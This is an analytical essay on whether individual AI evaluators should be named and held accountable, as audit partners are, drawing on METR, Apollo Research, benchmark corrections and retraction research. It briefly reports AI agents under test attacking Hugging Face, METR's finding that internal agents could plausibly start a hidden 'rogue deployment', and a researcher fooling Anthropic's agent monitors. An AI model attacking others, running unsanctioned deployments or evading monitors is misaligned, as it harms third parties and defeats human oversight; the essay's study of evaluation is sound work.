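Anyone can look up who has led the audit of a US public company since 2017. There seems to be no comparable record for AI evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do, with results reported to its developer, a government or the public. Readers nearly always learn which organisation did the evaluation and sometimes learn the researchers' names, but the people named may not be accountable for the report's conclusions.

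### Who tests AI systems for outsiders

Developers publish tests of their own systems, much as companies prepare their own accounts, and readers have the same reason to want an independent check. A small group of non-profits, government institutes and companies checks the most capable systems, known as frontier systems.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies how much AI systems can do without human help and whether they can speed up AI research. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments since March 2023 and marks 19 as partnerships with a developer. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download, so METR didn't need the developers' permission.

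Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and the non-profit SecureBio specialises in biological risks. The UK government's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart jointly evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Commercial testers include Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside a model.

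Audit firms depend on fees from the companies they audit. METR avoids that dependence by taking no compensation for its assessments, but it still needs access to the systems, which only the developer can give before release. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and that experts worry about evaluators' independence as a result. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back, so even an unpaid evaluator may have a reason to soften its criticism.

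Commercial testers can have closer ties to AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says that Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Access also affects how much blame an evaluator deserves for a wrong result. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside evaluators often have only "black-box" access, which lets them question a model and read its answers but not examine its internal workings. These limits make them more likely to miss a dangerous capability. An audit partner who can't get the evidence she needs can refuse to give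 a clean opinion. An evaluator can list what the test didn't cover, but readers may remember only the result.

### How METR's role has changed

METR wrote of its work on early models from OpenAI and Anthropic, "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." It called that work informal pilots or research collaborations.

METR gave several reasons. It had signed confidentiality agreements, so it was neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the findings to influence whether the companies released the models. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged that the Alignment Research Center, which METR was then part of, couldn't train GPT-4 further for particular tasks and never had the version that OpenAI released.

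By 2026 METR could see and publish much more. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, it used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and non-public information about how the companies used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

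Evaluators have since begun working inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using the model internally. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, but withheld customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. The next month OpenAI signed narrower agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

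METR's complaints about secrecy and poor access therefore apply much less to Anthropic now than they did in 2023. It is less clear whether METR's findings now affect a company's decisions, and Reuters mentions no requirement that Anthropic act on them.

### Names, permission to publish and money

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the three people who looked into the incident: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract. The report introduces them together and doesn't identify any one of them as responsible for its conclusions.

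One of the three also wrote a personal account, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, with a disclaimer that its opinions don't represent the investigator's employer or colleagues. Readers learn what one investigator thinks, which is more than they usually learn about an audit partner, but not who would be accountable for the joint report if it proved wrong.

METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report credits the findings to METR as a whole. One finding came from someone who spent weeks inside Anthropic and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the software that monitors its AI agents. This person appears in the summary only as "a METR researcher". METR lists its leadership and technical staff by name on its website, but readers can't tell from the list who worked on which report.

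In May 2026 METR also reviewed the section on AI systems automating research in an Anthropic risk report. It published an original and an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. METR (2026) says that it describes in an appendix to each version how it carried out the review and how the two versions differ. This helps readers see how a judgment changed, even if they can't tell who made it.

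The published terms of recent evaluations deal more with who controls the text than with who is personally responsible for it. The table is based on METR's incident report and accounts by Reuters and Mowshowitz.

| Evaluation | Who does the work | What the developer can do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt | OpenAI could remove non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms of the work |
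| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six METR employees | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
| SecureBio's review of the weapons chapter in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | SecureBio | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | A team of six, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

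A company can't black out parts of its auditor's published opinion, so even the most generous of these terms give the developer more control than an audit client has. After the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and changed the draft's structure, emphasis and tone. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

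Evaluators do have some protection. METR can publicly challenge Anthropic's redactions. Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Such a statement resembles an auditor's qualified opinion, and it would protect the reputation of a named evaluator who couldn't publish the decisive evidence.

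METR is also fairly open about conflicts of interest. It took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used free access to OpenAI's models that it valued at about $400,000. METR admits in the report that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. It didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this influenced its drafting and redaction decisions. METR says it nevertheless stands by its conclusions.

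That admission is more useful than the statement about payment because it shows that an evaluator, even without receiving a fee, can feel some of the pressure that an auditor feels from a paying client.

METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But readers can't tell from a rule about an organisation's income whether the person leading an evaluation used to work for the developer or hopes to work there next year. They would need a personal declaration for that.

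### What reports disclose about evaluators

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the best count of these disclosures in *Audit Cards*. They examined 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. They scored each report on nine items, from 0 (no information) to 2 (a full account).

Twelve of the 20 reports gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background, such as their evaluation experience. Only three gave any information about how the developer chose the evaluators, the contract terms or conflicts of interest. Even those three mostly described the people hired to take the same tests as the AI system for comparison, rather than the evaluation team.

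Outside evaluators disclosed no more about who did the evaluating than developers did. Seven of the reports came from METR, Apollo Research or the government institutes. Three of the seven contained nothing about the evaluators' expertise or background, and the other four contained only a little. All seven scored zero for disclosing how evaluators were selected and paid. Only developers' papers on the models Aya, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 received full marks for describing the evaluators.

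These scores use a crude three-point scale and measure what the reports disclosed, not how good the evaluations were. All the reports also predate the arrangements of 2026. The Hugging Face report, with its account of payment and redactions, discloses much more than those seven did.

Staufer and colleagues propose that every evaluation come with an "audit card", a standard summary of who did it, what they tested, how much access they had, who paid them and who reviewed the work. But the researchers would let a team describe its members' backgrounds as a group, without naming anyone, because evaluators may want privacy.

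An anonymous description helps readers judge one report but does little for a reputational bond. If a card says that the team has twenty years' experience in computer security and the evaluation turns out to be wrong, readers of the next report can't find out whether the same people worked on it. Form AP gives no information about a partner's expertise, but it lets readers trace her from one audit to the next.

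The researchers also interviewed ten experts, several of whom said that people currently judge evaluators informally, from impressions of their work and reputation. So reputation already matters in this field, at least among insiders, as Bob Herz said it did among US auditors.

### Authors and engagement partners

A list of authors credits contributors, but an engagement partner answers for the whole audit, including her staff's mistakes, and the regulator can punish her if she does the job badly.

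Suppose an evaluation report lists twelve authors and concludes that a model can't help with a serious cyberattack. A month after release, the model does help with one, and it turns out the evaluators gave it too few attempts at each task. A junior author may have chosen the number of attempts. A senior author may have checked only the statistics. The director who decided the evidence was good enough to publish may not be on the list. A reader could blame all twelve, which is unfair to most of them, or blame the organisation.

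Basu and Shekhar's toy model has only two workers, and when they share a reputation, the customer suspects both. With twelve authors, the customer presumably suspects each one less, so each has less to lose from a mistake and less reason to check the others' work. Publicly naming a researcher as responsible for the evaluation would remove the uncertainty about whom to blame.

But a long list of authors may more accurately describe how the work gets done. The large US audit firms objected to naming one person for a team's work, and that objection may be stronger for AI evaluations, because they can combine expertise in biology, computer security and model training, and few people could check all of the work.

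The title of lead evaluator also means very little without real authority. At BDO in the UK, partners' signatures appeared on audits they had barely supervised. An AI evaluator could be in a similar position if her director controls publication, or if the developer decides how long she has with the model. Readers would need to know what she was free to decide before blaming her for a wrong finding.

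Even without a lead evaluator, an author list could be more useful if it said who designed each test, who ran it and who approved the conclusions. Readers could then trace many mistakes to the right person. But the list still wouldn't give anyone a duty to make sure that the separate parts added up to a sound conclusion, which is much of what an engagement partner does.

### What the law requires

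Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice. They suggest three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to full access to the model's internals. These duties fall on the developer, so an evaluator who does poor work hasn't broken the code's access rules.

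Staufer and colleagues also looked at 21 laws, standards and company policies. Eleven required or recommended that reports say who the evaluators are. Of the six regimes they classed as regulations, only the EU's did, and they scored the AI Act together with a draft of the code. In their scoring, "who" again means expertise and background, so this isn't evidence that the EU requires anyone's name.

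Illinois has gone further towards a true audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) applies this requirement from January 2028 to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor must decide every year whether the developer has substantially complied with SB 315, assess its internal controls and identify any important departures from the law. The auditor must have appropriate expertise, be free of specified conflicts of interest, and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The developer must send the report to the state and publish a summary and a redacted version within 30 days.

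The audit covers the company's compliance and may include no new test of its models. An auditor could correctly report that a developer had followed the law, and one of the developer's models could still cause a disaster. The developer must separately disclose how it used third-party evaluators to assess catastrophic risks. Different people might be at fault, so a reader would need to know who led the audit and who led each evaluation.

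During debate on the Illinois bill, Senator John Curran complained that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that lawmakers then clarified who could do the job. TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments about safety. That is a fair concern if anyone wants to hold an individual responsible, because two competent AI auditors might disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, whereas a partner who approves false accounts has broken detailed rules.

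The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines a "person" as an individual, a partnership, a company or one of several other kinds of body, so the Act doesn't treat people and organisations as separate categories. Cooley's summary doesn't mention a public register of auditors or a named individual who must answer for the audit. Even if the report named an individual auditor, readers would need a way to find that person's other audits.

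According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a developer that breaks the law risks a penalty of at most $1 million the first time and at most $3 million after that, and only the state's attorney general can enforce these penalties. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Fines on the Big Four's UK firms took a similar share of revenue, which Brackley and colleagues considered far too small to deter anyone.

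Cooley describes no penalty for an auditor who wrongly approves a developer. Without a power like the FRC's to punish individual partners, a state that discovered a bad AI audit would have to rely on the market to avoid the auditor, which is possible only if the auditor's identity is known.

California's legislature has advanced a framework for independent verification organisations, or IVOs, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. The related bill is SB 813. As its name suggests, the framework is about organisations, but such a rule could also reach individuals if it required an organisation to name the person in charge of each verification.

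### Proposals for overseeing AI auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal associated with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), would give audits different levels of assurance, so that readers know how much confidence a result deserves. It calls for auditors who are independent, expert and well governed, and discusses alternatives to payment by the audited company. The proposal seems aimed mainly at audit bodies, since governance applies to organisations. Changing who pays would also affect an organisation's incentives more directly than an individual's.

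Another approach is to set minimum conditions for the work. Charnock and colleagues describe one standard, AEF-1, which requires enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. The day before Anthropic announced its new arrangement, METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Conditions like these would make it fairer to hold an evaluator responsible for a wrong finding, because she would have fewer obstacles to blame.

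Anthropic's three tiers of access work a little like private accreditation. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and needs permission to publish, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review. An organisation could therefore gain better access by doing good work, or remain in the bottom tier if it does a poor evaluation. But Anthropic decides who moves up, and if it prefers evaluators who cause little trouble, the system will reward the same deference that makes people distrust auditors who depend on their clients.

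These proposals would mostly license, grade or constrain organisations. None clearly gives one person the duties of an engagement partner. Audit cards would be the easiest to adapt, because they already have a space for describing the evaluators. A card could list the lead evaluator's name and personal interests, and the name of whoever approved publication. It would also need to include an identification number for the lead and any number from an earlier employer, as Form AP does for audit partners, so that readers could find the lead's earlier evaluations.

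## What a named AI researcher loses when a finding fails

Letting readers look up a lead evaluator's earlier work would give her more reason to be careful only if she then lost something when she made mistakes. Nobody seems to have tracked what happens to AI evaluators after a wrong finding, as Chi and colleagues did for audit partners in Taiwan. The closest thing to direct evidence is three corrections from 2026, by METR, OpenAI and the research group Epoch AI. All three appear to concern honest errors, which the organisations acknowledged in public.

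### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI system should complete half the time, where length means how long a human expert would need. For each system, METR fits a curve to the test results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

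METR's software should have chosen the time horizon (h) and steepness (β) that best matched the results, but it also penalised large values of β, which made every curve too shallow, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). This mattered most for the strongest systems, which complete most of METR's tasks. Few results show where their success rate drops to half, and a shallower curve reaches that point later. On 3 March 2026 METR made the penalty negligible, and recent systems' estimated horizons fell by up to 20%.

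METR noted the correction in its public log and later listed it in a progress report alongside its other published work. METR credits the longer explanation to Alexander Barry, but that doesn't make him responsible for the mistake. In the log and the explanation, METR doesn't say who made the mistake or who found it, or describe any consequence for anyone.

Barry's analysis suggests that it would be hard to judge a researcher by such mistakes. Other defensible ways of drawing the curve lower recent horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7. The margin of error often runs from half the estimate to double it, mainly because METR has only about 230 tasks. The mistake therefore changed the results less than several defensible choices do. One of the original study's main authors had already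 complained in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), published before the correction, that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

### Epoch AI's mathematics problems

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. In May 2026, Epoch announced that its own AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). A month later, it released a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, according to the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

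The ranking of AI systems hardly changed, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board. The original test had made AI systems look worse at mathematics than they were, because a system that solves a problem gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. That is fairly harmless in a mathematics test, but the same kind of error in a test of weapons knowledge could hide a dangerous capability.

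Epoch announced the correction in its own name and didn't say who wrote the faulty problems or missed the errors. Blaming one person would be hard anyway. More than 60 mathematicians created the original problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, so the average author wrote fewer than six. With 147 faulty problems, the weakness was probably in how Epoch checked them. No personal consequence is on record here either.

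Epoch had already been criticized over FrontierMath because OpenAI's funding became widely known only when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions, owned them, and could see all the solutions except those to 50 questions held back. This failure of disclosure has no known connection with the wrong answers, but OpenAI's access to the solutions made it one of the few outsiders that could have noticed them.

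### OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI system can fix real software bugs. OpenAI stopped using it on 23 February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explained that many of the benchmark's tests rejected correct solutions and that leading AI systems had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, built by the company Scale AI. OpenAI had checked SWE-Bench Pro for leaked answers and admitted that it wasn't perfect, but the announcement reported no audit of its tasks like the one that had found faults in SWE-bench Verified.

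The next day, an outsider posted *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the web forum LessWrong, after auditing 100 randomly chosen problems with help from Anthropic's Claude. Many of the tests barely checked the feature the problem asked for. In one case, the original programmers had made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the test expected that wrong behavior, so a correct solution would fail. A commenter who had checked the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the problems were unsolvable, and said the benchmark's maintainers hadn't replied when he raised this.

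OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported two reviews of the 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks in one review, and experienced software engineers found 249 in the other. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

The best pass rate had risen to 80.3%, yet only 66% to 73% of the tasks were sound, depending on which review is right. The top system must therefore have passed some broken tasks, even if it also passed every sound one. It might have done so because the tests were lenient or because it had seen the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI systems, had already dropped the test because some systems copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

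Both OpenAI announcements list "OpenAI" as the author. A reader can't tell who chose to recommend SWE-Bench Pro or whether the same people decided to withdraw the recommendation. Scale AI built the test, so part of any blame belongs outside OpenAI.

### Why three quiet corrections prove little

None of these public accounts describes anyone losing a job, a promotion or a client. This is only weak evidence that mistakes have no consequences for researchers, because outsiders didn't know whom to penalise and employers rarely publicise discipline. Aobdia and Petacchi needed confidential data to find out that US audit firms were moving partners after restatements.

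The mistakes were also mild, and none is known to have led a company to release a dangerous system. An evaluator who vouched for a system that someone then used to attack a hospital might face a much harsher reaction, but so far there is no such case to study.

### What a retraction costs a scientist

Scientists are a better comparison than audit partners in one respect, because they publish findings under their own names and depend on reputation for jobs and funding. When a journal retracts an article, anyone can see the retraction and who wrote the article, so researchers can check whether other scientists also lose confidence in the authors' earlier work.

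*The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) compared university researchers who had an article retracted with similar researchers who hadn't, before and after the retraction. Citations to the first group's earlier articles fell by about 10% relative to the other group's. Those articles hadn't changed, so other scientists seem to have revised their opinion of the author. This is much like what happened in China, where share prices fell at a failed auditor's other clients.

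However, an average over all retractions mostly measures what researchers lose through misconduct. Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012), in *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*, reviewed 2,047 retracted articles in biology and medicine. They attributed 67% to misconduct, including fraud, plagiarism and publishing the same work twice, and 21% to error.

Azoulay and colleagues found that retractions for misconduct hurt the reputations of eminent scientists more than those of less distinguished ones, but they found no such gap after honest mistakes. Because that result compares two groups, it doesn't show that honest mistakes did no harm. *The Retraction Penalty* (2013), by Lu, Jin, Uzzi and colleagues, gives better evidence on that point. It matched each author's earlier articles with similar articles by other people. Citations to each earlier article fell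 by an average of 6.9% a year after a retraction, but not when the authors had reported the error themselves.

Scientists who report their own errors may be more careful than others, or may report only small errors, so self-reporting may not be what protected their reputations. Still, METR, Epoch and OpenAI all announced their own corrections. If readers of AI evaluations react as scientists do, the people responsible for the errors might have lost little even if the organisations had named them.

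In *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2025) linked a database of retractions to records of who published what and with whom, to measure effects beyond citations. Authors often stopped publishing after a retraction, particularly if they were inexperienced or the retraction attracted wide attention. Those who continued formed more collaborations than similar authors without a retraction, so a scientist who keeps publishing through the first few years afterwards can apparently recover.

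Authors who stop publishing may still be doing research. Some presumably moved to companies that keep their work private, just as most of the partners who stopped auditing China's listed companies after Zhongtianqin's collapse were still working as accountants. The problem would be worse in AI, where much of the work happens inside companies. A researcher might disappear from the published record because her reputation was damaged and she left an evaluator, or because a developer hired her for her excellent work.

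### Who gets the blame in a team

Teams produce most AI evaluations, and retractions offer some evidence about how outsiders divide the blame. In *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (2019), Jin, Jones, Lu and colleagues examined the earlier work of scientists who had co-authored a retracted article. Eminent co-authors lost few citations, while less eminent ones lost substantially more, especially if they had worked with someone eminent.

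That pattern can arise even if readers are perfectly fair. Suppose that 20% of unknown researchers are careless and 2% of eminent ones are, and that a joint article fails whenever at least one of its two authors is careless. An unknown researcher and an eminent one will then fail together with probability

1 − 0.80 × 0.98 = 21.6%.

After a failure, the chance that the unknown author is careless rises from 20% to about 93% (0.20 divided by 0.216, the chance that the article fails). For the eminent author it rises from 2% to only about 9%. If both authors were unknown, the article would fail 36% of the time, and after a failure each would have a 56% chance of being careless. These numbers are invented, but they show why working with someone famous can make a failure worse for a junior colleague.

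Azoulay and colleagues' finding about eminent scientists seems to contradict Jin and colleagues' finding, but the former compared scientists across different retractions, while the latter compared co-authors on the same article. A misconduct inquiry may also establish who was guilty, which leaves less room to assume it was the junior author.

If a finding fails, a long author list on an AI evaluation could do the most harm to the people who had the least control over the work. Similarly, when a partner's audit failed in China, the partner's colleagues lost market share if they had no track record of their own. Naming one senior person as answerable for the evaluation might protect her junior colleagues, if readers believed she had really supervised the work.

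### Whether anyone would notice a missed danger

The three corrections suggest that the chance of exposing a mistake depends heavily on how much of a test is public. Anyone could download the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, and an outsider found serious faults within a day of OpenAI's recommendation. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 remaining problems, and it found the errors in its own review. METR is in between. About 15% of its tasks are public, but it publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can check the statistics without seeing most of the tasks. At least one, Gus Hamilton, fitted a different curve to the data.

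Publishing everything isn't a good solution, because developers might train their systems on the tasks, deliberately or not, and the scores would then mean very little. Evaluators keep tasks secret to make the results more trustworthy, but the secrecy also makes their mistakes harder to find.

A missed danger is harder still to detect. A company's bankruptcy is public, but a system's dangerous ability may never be used. Even if the system does cause harm, this may not show that the evaluator made a mistake, because the developer may have changed the system since the evaluation or the evaluator may have lacked the access needed to find the problem. A correct warning can also look wrong afterwards if the developer fixed the fault before release.

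Outsiders also can't calculate what share of an evaluator's work fails. METR warns readers not to treat its published time horizons as a complete record of the most capable systems. It publishes an estimate once a system is public and METR is confident in the figure. This policy is sensible, but readers can't tell whether METR abandoned an evaluation or never began it.

Suppose evaluators have missed a danger. Say there is a 50% chance that it causes visible harm, a 40% chance that outsiders then connect the harm with that evaluation, and a 25% chance that they can identify the person responsible. Her overall chance of exposure is

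0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 5%.

If exposure would cost her 500,000 in future income, the expected cost of missing the danger is 25,000. Publishing her name as lead evaluator would raise the last probability from 25% to 100%, and the expected cost to 100,000. These invented numbers favor the case for naming, because they assume that the name is the right one. Even so, her chance of exposure is only 20%, and naming more people cannot raise it. Only more visible harms or better records of what each evaluation covered would raise it.

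### Who chooses evaluators and who hires them

Developers mostly appear to choose organisations, rather than individual researchers, as evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have described agreements with METR, Apollo Research and similar bodies, and nothing published suggests that either developer asked for a particular researcher. Evaluators do sometimes seek out individuals, as METR did when it brought in Ryan Greenblatt from another organisation for the Hugging Face investigation.

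Employers choose individuals, and some people move between developers and evaluators. The US Department of Commerce announced in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute Leadership Team* (2024) that Paul Christiano would be the institute's head of AI safety. He had run a team at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, which METR was once part of. His good record evidently followed him through three employers, but no failure was involved, so his case can't show whether a bad reputation would also follow a researcher.

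Nobody appears to have published a count of how many researchers move from AI developers to evaluators, or from evaluators to developers. A count would be useful because these moves affect researchers' incentives. Someone who has left a developer for an evaluator knows how the developer works, but may also have friends there or own shares in it. Someone at an evaluator who hopes to join a developer has a reason to keep that developer happy.

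The last incentive could be larger than the reputational bond. Suppose a job at a developer would pay an evaluator 300,000 a year more than she earns now, for five years. If a harsh report lowered her chance of getting the job by ten percentage points, it would cost her 150,000 on average, ignoring interest. That is more than the 100,000 in the previous example, even with her name on the evaluation. But a developer that wanted candid staff might be more likely to hire her after a harsh report, and then wanting the job would make her more careful. We have no good evidence on which kind of developer is more common, although US audit partners who reported serious weaknesses in a client's controls tended to end up with worse clients.

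Evaluators are often early in their careers, so they may have decades of income to protect, unlike a partner near retirement. But less of that income is at risk when their skills are scarce. METR reported early in 2026 that it was "investing heavily in hiring". If several organisations want the same few experts, a researcher with one wrong finding may have little trouble getting another job, so she would have less to lose than the length of her career suggests.

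### When the organisation takes the blame

METR, Epoch and OpenAI each presented their corrections as the organisation's own. This shielded whoever had made the mistake, so individual researchers had less of their own reputation at stake.

Mistakes are also easier to admit when the organisation takes the blame. Whoever finds an error in an evaluation has often worked on it, and she may hesitate to report it if a public correction will name her or a friend. Epoch might have been slower to review all 350 FrontierMath problems if the results would have embarrassed dozens of mathematicians by name. Basu and Shekhar's toy model predicts a similar reluctance when audit firms publish partners' names.

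Employers could keep this benefit by imposing no penalty on researchers who quickly report their own mistakes and a heavy one on those who conceal them. Suppose a researcher finds an error that outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering. If reporting it costs her 30,000 and being caught after hiding it costs 200,000, hiding it costs 20,000 on average, so a selfish researcher would keep quiet. If reporting carried no penalty, she would report the error however small the chance of discovery. The evidence on self-reported retractions suggests that scientists already make roughly this distinction.

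### Too many warnings or too few

A named evaluator could protect herself by exaggerating a system's dangers. If readers remember missed dangers better than false alarms, as audit clients in Taiwan seem to, she gains little by reporting that it is probably safe. A false alarm about AI is also harder to expose than one about a company's finances. Too many warnings would delay useful systems, and developers might start to ignore the evaluators who issued them.

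She could also protect herself by saying less. She might refuse difficult evaluations, list so many limitations that no conclusion remains, or withhold a rough but useful estimate. The developer's power to choose evaluators also encourages this, because a vague report is unlikely to offend the developer.

METR's handling of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview suggests a better way to publish an uncertain finding. In May 2026, METR added an estimate for an early version of the system to its chart, with a notice that METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. If the estimate turns out to be wrong, readers can check whether the error lies in the range METR warned about, which is a fairer test of a researcher's judgment than whether the number was right.
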